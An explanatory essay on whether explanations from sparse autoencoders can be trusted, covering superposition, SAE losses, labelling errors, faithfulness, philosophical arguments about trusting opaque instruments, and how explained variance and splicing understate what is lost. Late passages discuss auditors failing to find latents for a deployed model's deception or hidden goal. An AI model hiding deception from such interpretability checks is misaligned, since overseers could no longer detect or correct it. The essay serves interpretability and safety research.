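# Can an explanation built on a sparse autoencoder be trusted when the autoencoder is itself partly opaque?

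## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which parts of it are opaque?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a large language model, to break that activity into parts people can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network being studied, called the target model, produces a list of numbers at each layer, often several thousand long. This list is called an activation. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large set. People or other language models then attach a short description to each entry.

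Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, date the method's first successes on small language models to late 2023. In 2024 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among their newest models. One entry that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man".

An explanation built on a sparse autoencoder describes the target model in terms learned by a second network, the autoencoder. The explanation's value therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, which nobody can yet fully interpret either.

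### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons, which each contribute one number to an activation, are in practice hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

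The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. In this literature, a feature is a concept or variable that the target model itself represents. An activation x is then a weighted sum of feature directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights are zero at any one time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the assumption that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

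In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon interfere with one another, so one feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but sparse features are seldom present at the same time. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features than a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

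Whether large language models work this way is less certain. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), an early SAE paper, called superposition "one hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons. Some features also seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The word "feature" itself has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used one that they admitted is slightly circular. It defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

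### Encoder, decoder and loss

If the hypothesis holds, every activation is a short sum whose terms nobody knows, and an SAE is an attempt to recover the terms. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a simple function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the SAE. Each latent has a row in E, which governs when and how strongly it fires, and a column in D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D together are called the dictionary. The reconstruction error is x − x̂, the part of x missing from the reconstruction.

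Early papers used "feature" both for these learned units and for whatever the target model represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, calls the learned units "latents" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters here because a given latent may not match a feature.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations:

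loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the active latents, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. Without a penalty of this sort, the task would be trivial, because the autoencoder could copy the activation into its longer list of latents. Researchers usually report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once.

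The loss does not measure whether people can understand the latents. Researchers hope that rebuilding activations from only a few latents will make those latents understandable, but Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a limiting case in which an infinitely large dictionary holds a separate direction for every possible activation and rebuilds each one perfectly with a single latent. Such an SAE would score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything.

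Five designs recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU**, the original design, sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and needs no penalty.
- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, spreads the same budget over a batch of activations, so that some use a single latent and others more than 80.
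- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and charges for the number of active latents instead of their total strength.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another and require each to rebuild the activation without the larger ones, which protects general latents from being broken up into narrow ones.

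Each design makes an assumption about the target model. TopK assumes that every activation has the same number of parts, while BatchTopK assumes only that the average number is fixed. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes these assumptions precise by deriving the probability distribution over latents that each sparsity rule is equivalent to. An SAE based on the wrong assumption will still train and return a list of latents.

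### Two ways to rebuild the same activation

A case with two numbers is enough to show how much the sparsity rule decides. Suppose that a target model's activation is (3, 4). Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

So can a single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8):

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases. The L1 penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. JumpReLU's penalty, which counts active latents, is also lower for the single latent.

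The comparison of 7 with 5 is fair only because all three directions have length 1. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening its decoder directions and lowering its strengths. For example, the direction (6, 8) at strength 0.5 also gives (3, 4), with a tenth of the penalty. Designers therefore usually fix the length of the decoder directions when they use this penalty. The L1 penalty also makes the SAE understate the activation, even when it has exactly the right direction. With λ = 1, the loss for the single latent is lowest at strength 4.5, where the SAE returns (2.7, 3.6), because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

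Suppose the first number stands for a colour and the second for a shape, and later layers of the target model use them separately. Then the pair of latents is the true description and the single latent is an artefact. If instead the two numbers always rise and fall together because the target model uses them as one variable, the single latent is correct. The activation is (3, 4) and the loss is the same in both cases, so the training objective selects a description regardless of how the target model uses the numbers. Feeding the reconstruction back into the target model and watching the output would not distinguish the two descriptions either, because both reconstruct the same two numbers.

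A real SAE trains on billions of activations, which constrain what it learns. If colour and shape vary independently, activations such as (3, 0) and (0, 4) will also occur, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) cannot rebuild those. An SAE with room for only two latents would then usually do best by keeping the separate ones. With room for a third, it can keep both and add a latent for the common combination, which lowers the penalty further. This fits what Bussmann and colleagues report in the Matryoshka paper. In their example, an SAE learns "red triangle" as one latent although red and triangle are independent in the target model. They find that such distortions get worse as dictionaries grow.

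How often this happens in large models is an open question. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for the effect in a toy model with two hidden dimensions. A commenter objected that the supposedly composed directions in their first data set were the better description of the data. The reply under the same post conceded that the data set's true features were not the intended ones, even though the data had been made by hand. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to Gemma Scope, still list spurious combinations among the problems to investigate.

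### From an activation to a claim about the target model

An explanation usually has the form "the target model gave this answer because it was representing such-and-such". It starts from a recorded activation. Anyone who can run the model can record the activation exactly, but the recording covers only one layer and one token. McDougall and colleagues warn that if a feature spreads over several layers, SAEs trained on each layer independently can give an incomplete picture.

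The encoder next turns the activation into a few active latents. It may merge two features, as with (3, 4), or divide one among several latents. It may also leave a latent inactive when the information is present, because a narrower latent activates instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore caution against reading an inactive latent as absent information. They also point out that the encoder applies one fixed rule to every activation, and that searching for the best sparse sum for each one can do better with the same dictionary.

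Each latent then needs a label, a short description in words. With millions of latents, language models write most of the labels. In the procedure of McDougall and colleagues, a model is given passages on which the latent fires and passages on which it does not, and proposes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to sort a shuffled list of passages into those that fire and those that do not. The labels therefore depend on another opaque network, and they can pass a test while being too broad. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop" scored well because the automated method used at the time gave little weight to false positives. Someone who trusted that label and saw no response to "bus stop" might wrongly conclude that the target model had failed to detect the word,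 even though every number in the calculation was correct.

The last step is to infer what the target model does from a labelled latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three cases. A latent may predict the sentiment of a text, it may allow someone to steer the sentiment of the output, or it may correspond to a variable that the model uses to determine sentiment. Only the last makes an explanation faithful, meaning true of the target model's internal process. For claims about mechanism, their survey rates a latent's activity when the behaviour occurs as weak evidence. It rates an intervention, in which researchers change the latent and observe the predicted change in the output, as moderate evidence. Stronger support requires controls for the reconstruction error and tests of other routes through the network that could have produced the same effect.

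### What is open and what is not

Much of an SAE is fully open to inspection. Lieberum and colleagues published the weights of more than 2,000 SAEs under a permissive licence. An SAE computes its output using two matrix multiplications, a simple function between them, and some constants, so a small example can be worked out by hand. Because the decoder is a plain sum, we can calculate exactly how much each active latent contributed to each number in the reconstruction. There is no comparably short account of the many layers of a language model. The criticism that an SAE is a second black box must therefore be about something other than how it computes its output.

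It is harder to explain why training produced this dictionary and not another. The result depends on the data, the sparsity rule, the number of latents and the starting values, and modest changes to these can affect it. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20 but only 23.4% with k set to 50. In a language model, nobody knows the right value of k, or whether there is one. Training can also leave much of a dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents never fired without countermeasures, though they cut this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

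An individual latent's meaning is known only to the extent that somebody has checked it, and Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for the quality of an SAE or its latents, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the sentence in 2025.

Anyone can compute the reconstruction error exactly by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation, but the result is a list of numbers in the same form as the activation and just as hard to read. Some of the error may be noise, but some is certainly structure, since larger SAEs capture features that smaller ones miss. McDougall and colleagues list how much is missing, and how much that matters, as an open problem.

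Size adds to the difficulty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each of an SAE's two matrices has 73,728 × 2,304 entries, or about 170 million, so one layer needs about 340 million weights. The target model has 26 layers and 2.61 billion parameters (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). Korznikov and colleagues covered only two of those layers. The table's totals for all 26 layers are calculated from the published dimensions, leaving out the small lists of constants, and do not appear in these papers. Lieberum and colleagues did release SAEs of the two smaller widths for every layer.

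| Latents per layer | Weights in one SAE | Weights in 26 SAEs | Multiple of the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 1.96 billion | 0.75 |
| 65,536 | 302 million | 7.85 billion | 3.0 |
| 73,728 | 340 million | 8.83 billion | 3.4 |

At the larger widths, the SAEs together have more parameters than the model they explain. With 73,728 latents per SAE, covering eight layers is enough to exceed the model's size. With 16,384, the SAEs have fewer parameters than the model, so the comparison depends on the width the researcher chooses. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement reports over 1 trillion trained parameters in total, for a family of models whose largest member has 27 billion. That total includes transcoders (relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes) and many alternative versions for the same layer.

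Reading a single explanation takes less work than the number of weights suggests, because a reader needs labels only for the active latents. At an L0 of 160, one of the settings that Korznikov and colleagues used, about 0.2% of the latents are active on a typical token. Checking the whole dictionary would require about 1.9 million labels for this small model, which has 26 layers with 73,728 latents each.

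## Why might a second model fail to transfer trust, and what is the reply?

Nobody will check all 1.9 million labels before reading an explanation, so anyone who accepts an SAE's account of a language model is relying on one largely unchecked network to understand another. Some critics conclude that this gives no good grounds for trust, while others conclude only that the grounds are limited, which is much easier to defend.

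### The objection in two strengths

The strong version is a regress, in which every explainer needs an explainer of its own:

1. A person has good grounds to trust an explanation only if they have good grounds to trust the tool that produced it.
2. A person has good grounds to trust a tool only if somebody can explain how it produces its results.
3. Nobody can explain how an SAE produces its results without using a further tool that is just as opaque.
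4. A series of opaque tools, each explaining the one before, never supplies the missing grounds, however long it is.
5. Therefore, nobody has good grounds to trust an explanation that an SAE produced.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make nearly this argument about medical AI. They call the opaque algorithm A and the program meant to make it interpretable P. P might group the data misleadingly or ignore an important variable, so for all the user knows, "P is as opaque as A". Until somebody shows that P is transparent, P gives the user only the belief that they have understood A.

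The weak version claims less:

1. An SAE explanation is true of the target model only to the extent that the SAE represents that model correctly.
2. SAEs lose part of the activation, and researchers have checked only some of their latents.
3. Therefore, an SAE explanation makes the target model partly transparent at best, and nobody knows exactly how far.

The weak conclusion is hard to deny, but SAE explanations could still be quite valuable if it is true. The strong conclusion would make them worthless, but two of its premises are doubtful. Premise 3 treats opacity as all or nothing. An SAE's calculations can be inspected, and only the origin and meaning of its latents require further tools to explain. A series of tools, each less opaque than the last, could eventually end. Premise 2 is too demanding as a general rule, since people had good grounds to trust their eyesight long before anyone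 could explain vision.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The worry is older than the use of SAEs on large language models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to the common practice of building a second model to explain one that nobody can read. For decisions such as parole or medical treatment, she recommended using a model simple enough to read instead.

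Rudin's boldest claim is that explanations from a second model "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that people cannot trust it.

Rudin's argument fits SAEs only loosely. She was writing about models that copy another model's predictions and could in principle replace it. An SAE reconstructs the activation at one layer, and the target model still has to compute everything before and after that layer, so even an SAE with no reconstruction error could not replace it. An explanation can also leave things out without being false. Her point about the 10% still applies, though, because the user of an SAE usually cannot tell which latents are misleading.

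Rudin's discussion of COMPAS is more damaging. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that this does not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race can therefore predict the output of COMPAS fairly well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces it, since COMPAS itself may use only age and criminal history.

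SAE researchers have an advantage over ProPublica because they can record the target model's internal state. But they can still make the same mistake about that state, as in the example where a single latent reconstructed (3, 4) perfectly whether or not the target model represented colour and shape separately.

Rudin also makes the practical objection that someone with a faulty black box and an incomplete explanation has two models to troubleshoot. Anyone who gets a surprising result from an SAE has this problem, since the fault may lie in the SAE or in the model it is meant to explain.

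She goes too far, though, when she says that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either. They may have other reasons to trust it, such as years of accurate predictions. Conversely, a perfectly accurate explanation might show that a model is unfit for use. An SAE can at most justify trust in claims about the target model.

### An explanation of a substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a recent version of this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They mainly criticize a newer method that turns activations into English sentences, but they begin with transcoders. When researchers trace an answer through a transcoder that stands in for part of a language model, they are primarily explaining the substitute. Their explanation holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists'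 use of model organisms, where researchers study a manageable species to draw conclusions about another.

The usual evidence of faithfulness is that the substitute gives the same outputs as the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that this cannot settle whether the substitute is faithful, because two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original.

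The same substitution can occur with an SAE. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), a proposal for certifying SAEs, makes it explicit by defining a "proxy", which is the target model with its later layers running on the reconstruction instead of the true activation. This proxy is much closer to the target model than ProPublica's linear model was to COMPAS, because most of it is the target model. If the two give the same outputs, the reconstruction has kept the information the later layers need, but this doesn't show that the latents divide up that information the way those layers do.

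Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. This standard would catch a substitute that reached the right answer through different steps, but it would not distinguish between the two exact descriptions of (3, 4). To tell them apart, someone has to change one part and see what the target model does next.

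Šekrst and Geld agree that such interventions help. If researchers replace a "Texas" component with a "California" one and the original model's answer changes to match, the check is partly independent of the substitute. But the component still comes from the transcoder, so they think the intervention reduces the problem without removing it.

### What a chain of steps does to confidence

Getting from an activation to a claim about the target model takes several steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the result. Suppose that there are four: the reconstruction keeps the relevant information, the latent fires when it should, its label is right, and the target model uses what the label describes. The figure of 90% for each is only an illustration. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four hold is

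0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

or about 66%. For the whole chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would have to hold about 97.4% of the time.

The steps are probably not independent in practice. For instance, a latent that merges two features is likely to fire at the wrong times and also to get a misleading label. If the failures always coincided, the chain would hold 90% of the time, and if they never coincided, 60%, so 66% is near the bottom of the possible range. That figure is the probability that every step holds, and the claim can still be true by luck when a step fails.

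A direct check of the final claim escapes the multiplication. Suppose an SAE suggests that a language model recommended a drug because of one laboratory value in the patient's record. Someone can change that value, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes, without using the SAE at all. Say that this check comes out positive 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Starting from 66%, a positive result gives, by Bayes' rule,

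(0.656 × 0.9) / (0.656 × 0.9 + 0.344 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

Someone who ignored the SAE and started from 50% would reach 90% with the same check. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the check, and weak steps earlier in the chain matter much less.

How much a positive result is worth depends on how often false claims also pass:

| Positive when the claim is true | Positive when the claim is false | Confidence after a positive result |
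|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 94% |
| 90% | 60% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% |

A test provides no evidence for a claim if false claims pass it as often as true ones. Intervening on the SAE's own latents could provide only partial evidence, because a direction that misled the reader may also push the output in the expected way. Changing the laboratory value bypasses the SAE, and if the recommendation changes too, the model depends on that value. However, it may do so by some route other than the latent in question.

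### Trusting an instrument before understanding it

Scientists have often relied on tools they could not fully explain. Biologists used light microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe worked out, in the 1870s, how they form an image. In the chapter on microscopes in *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking remarks that even the light microscope "does not work in the way that most untutored people suppose". If premise 2 of the regress were right, nobody would have had good grounds to trust the observations made during those two centuries.

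The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* recounts Hacking's argument that people could trust their microscopes because different instruments agreed. Each kind of instrument has its own systematic errors, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two very different physical systems produced the same pattern of dots by mistake. Hacking also pointed to tiny grids that people make and then view through a microscope. Since they already know what the grid looks like, they can check whether the microscope shows it correctly.

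SAEs have few tests of this kind. The closest to Hacking's grid uses artificial data in which researchers plant the features themselves. Such tests can expose a bad setting, as they did for the TopK SAE whose k was too high. But a good result carries over to a language model only if the model resembles the artificial data, and nobody knows how closely it does. For some latents, the text that the model reads is a better standard. Researchers can check a "Korean text" latent against the passage itself, because people can tell whether a passage is in Korean. They have no such standard for a latent that supposedly represents a hidden plan.

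Agreement between independent instruments is also harder to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hacking's answer incomplete, because sometimes only one type of apparatus is available. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same loss are more like two microscopes from one factory than a light microscope and an electron microscope. If the loss favours merging colour with shape, both SAEs may merge them, and their agreement will be poor evidence that the target model does the same.

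There is also a risk of circular reasoning. The sociologist Harry Collins described an "experimenters' regress", in which researchers can judge whether a technique works only by whether it produces the data they expect. Judging an SAE to be good because its latents look sensible is circular in the same way. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in experimental inquiry*, argued against Collins that experiment can break the circle. For an SAE, that would probably require a method that shares neither its training objective nor its labels.

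The analogy is also weaker because no theory as settled as optics predicts when SAE training will recover a model's features. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) traces the microscope's reliability partly to the laws of optics, which guide its construction and calibration, and partly to a scientific community that can accept or reject an observation. SAEs also have such a community. The history of the microscope refutes premise 2 as a general rule, but it does not show that SAEs have earned the same trust.

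### Relying on a record

Computational reliabilism rejects premise 2. On this view, a person has good grounds to believe a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops the view for computer simulations and borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine gives no reason to expect another.

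Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. Verification means checking that a program computes what it should, which is easy for an SAE. Validation means comparing the results with the real system, which is again limited by the shortage of known features. Robustness analysis tests whether models with different structures agree on a result, and it is informative only if the models differ enough. A useful history would have to include the explanations that turned out to be false as well as the successes.

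A good record also supports trust only in the task it measures. Durán discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals". It was about 95% accurate. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán denies that any of this gives grounds for believing that a particular person is a criminal. Similarly, an SAE's score for rebuilding activations doesn't measure whether its labels are accurate. Even a good record for labels such as "Korean text" is weak support for a label such as "deception".

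Reliabilism does not completely remove the regress either. Durán and Formanek require the sources of reliability to be reliable themselves, and they admit they cannot say where this "retrospective reliability chain" ends. But their chain is easier to accept than the original regress, because each step requires evidence of reliability rather than a complete understanding of the tool.

If a good record is enough, people might not need the SAE, since they could rely on the language model's own record. Durán and Jongsma take roughly this position on medical AI, using the regress to argue that trust should rest on reliability rather than transparency. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the reasoning behind such views as a call for consistency, with machine-learning models held to the same evidential standards as other medical interventions. An SAE would then matter most where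 the language model's record is lacking, such as in untested situations, but confirmed SAE explanations are probably scarce there too.

### A source of hypotheses

A more modest defence is that an SAE can be useful just as a source of ideas. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially useful for discovering concepts a researcher could not have specified in advance. They observe that the main negative results come from tasks with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, while the positive results come from open questions, such as which concepts predict how much attention a news headline gets.

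If an SAE only suggests hypotheses, its opacity has little bearing on whether they are true. Šekrst and Geld invoke Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. A hypothesis has to be justified by something other than its origin. If an SAE suggests that surprising headlines attract more clicks, a researcher can test the idea on new headlines without the SAE.

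New data are essential, because a large dictionary will produce many accidental matches. If a researcher compares 73,728 latents with an outcome unrelated to any of them, about 3,700 will seem related to it at the usual 5% threshold.

This is the soundest reply, but it concedes that an SAE justifies nothing by itself. Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the other evidence will be available when it matters. They say of the method that produces English sentences that the advice to verify its output by other means "is sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can test hypotheses about ordinary behaviour, but when they suspect a deployed model of deception, they have no known truth to test against. The same difficulty seems to apply to SAEs, although researchers can sometimes elicit the suspected behaviour. The discovery defence doesn't help with absences. An auditor who finds no latent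 for deception has no hypothesis to test, and the dictionary may have missed the deception.

### What doctors could use an SAE for

The difference between suggesting a hypothesis and justifying a decision matters in medicine. Metzger, Patil and colleagues hope that SAEs will help make language models safe for clinical use (*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, *JMIR AI*, 2026). They imagine a model that diagnoses acute heart failure while latents for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart are active. The output becomes more meaningful if latents for weak pumping and a raised blood marker of heart strain are also active.

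Even so, Metzger and colleagues describe SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". If a model recommends an unsafe drug, for example, an SAE might help show whether it ignored an allergy in the patient's record. The latents cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. This would be true even of a perfect SAE, because a faithful account of how a model reached its diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is right.

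Another difficulty is that reviewers may label the same latent differently. Metzger and colleagues suggest that if a latent responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", one physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". A myocardial infarction, or heart attack, damages the heart muscle and raises troponin in the blood, while unstable angina does not. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping the full range of reviewers' labels and reporting how well the reviewers agree, instead of taking a majority vote.

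*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system. The maps made the radiologists more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A hospital could reasonably act on a result like this without deciding whether the maps are faithful. SAEs would need their own trial, and the heart failure case in the *JMIR AI* article can't replace one because it is hypothetical.

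Clinicians' confidence cannot replace a trial. Hatherley and colleagues also report a study in which explanations with no informative content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer research and care, notes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them.

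### Conditions for a trustworthy explanation

Trusting an SAE explanation does not require a complete understanding of the SAE. It does require evidence on more specific points:

1. The SAE loses little of what matters for the behaviour in question. A small average error is not enough if the missing part contains the relevant feature.
2. The result does not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values of training.
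3. The tests can detect failure, so that a bad SAE or a false explanation would be likely to score worse than a good one.
4. The latents fire when they should, and their labels describe them correctly.
5. The target model uses what the latents describe.

The condition about arbitrary choices needs care, because two explanations of the same model can differ without contradicting each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two groups of researchers studied the same task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that did contradict each other, so at least one must have been wrong. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs or as a collection of cells, depending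 on what they want to know. Similarly, it may be harmless for a larger dictionary to divide one latent into several finer ones, but it is a problem if two training runs support contradictory claims about the target model.

The conditions also matter to different degrees for different claims. A strong direct check can make up for weaknesses in the other conditions when the claim is that a model used a particular piece of information. But if the claim is that a model has no hidden goal, there is no latent to intervene on, so the auditor depends on the SAE having lost nothing important and on the right latent firing whenever such a goal is present.

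## How much of the model's behaviour does the autoencoder lose?

An auditor who finds no latent for a hidden goal needs to know how much the SAE left out. Researchers usually measure this with explained variance, which compares the reconstruction with the original activation, and splicing, which compares what the target model does when it runs on each. An SAE can score close to 100% on either measure and still lose a great deal.

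### Explained variance

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1, or 100%. The forum post *PSA* warns that two software packages for SAEs, SAELens and SAEBench, used a different formula, which seems to give more weight to activations near the average. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

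A bigger problem is that squaring gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In many language models a few numbers in the activation become enormous at certain tokens, often regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, then

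total unexplained = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Suppose the main direction accounts for 97% of the variance (w = 0.97), and an SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly but loses a third of the remaining variance. The SAE then misses 0.03 × 1/3, or 1%, of the total variance, so it scores 99%. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

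The size of this distortion in published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the total unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the two shares were almost equal. OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length before encoding it, which removes most of the distortion.

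Delisle and Tan also propose removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Before this correction, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The correction reduced the error outside that direction by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model, and the damage from splicing by up to 44%, so a good deal of the error remained.

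Even a corrected score weights all missing variance equally, whether or not the target model uses it. Researchers have to run the model to find out whether it uses the missing variance.

### Splicing and "loss recovered"

In a splicing test, researchers run the target model's later layers on the SAE's reconstruction and compare the loss on ordinary text with that of the unaltered model. A language model's loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Many papers convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

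loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss when researchers replace the whole activation with zeros. Suppose that the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12 and the spliced loss is 2.3:

(12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.97

The SAE recovers 97% of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces the layer's output with zeros. That baseline damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

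We can better judge the rise of 0.3 by asking how much less training compute would have had the same effect. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases. Suppose, for illustration, that loss can never fall below 1.7, and that the part above 1.7 halves whenever compute increases 100-fold. The original model's loss is 0.3 above this minimum and the spliced model's is 0.6 above it, so the spliced model is as good as one trained with 1% of the compute. If the loss had risen from 4.7 to 5.0 instead, the figure would be about 53%, so the same rise is a much greater setback for a good model than for a poor one.

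Gao and colleagues proposed this measure in 2024 and applied it to their SAE with 16 million latents. The SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the spliced model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

That figure comes from one SAE on a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how recent SAEs would do. It is still a standard example, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) quotes it to show how much splicing degrades a model. Converting a spliced model's loss into equivalent training compute is hard to repeat, because it requires loss measurements from comparable models trained with less compute. The research group EleutherAI had no such data for Gemma 2 9B and could only guess that its spliced model was equivalent to one trained with much less compute (*Generating text using NL to simulate activations*).

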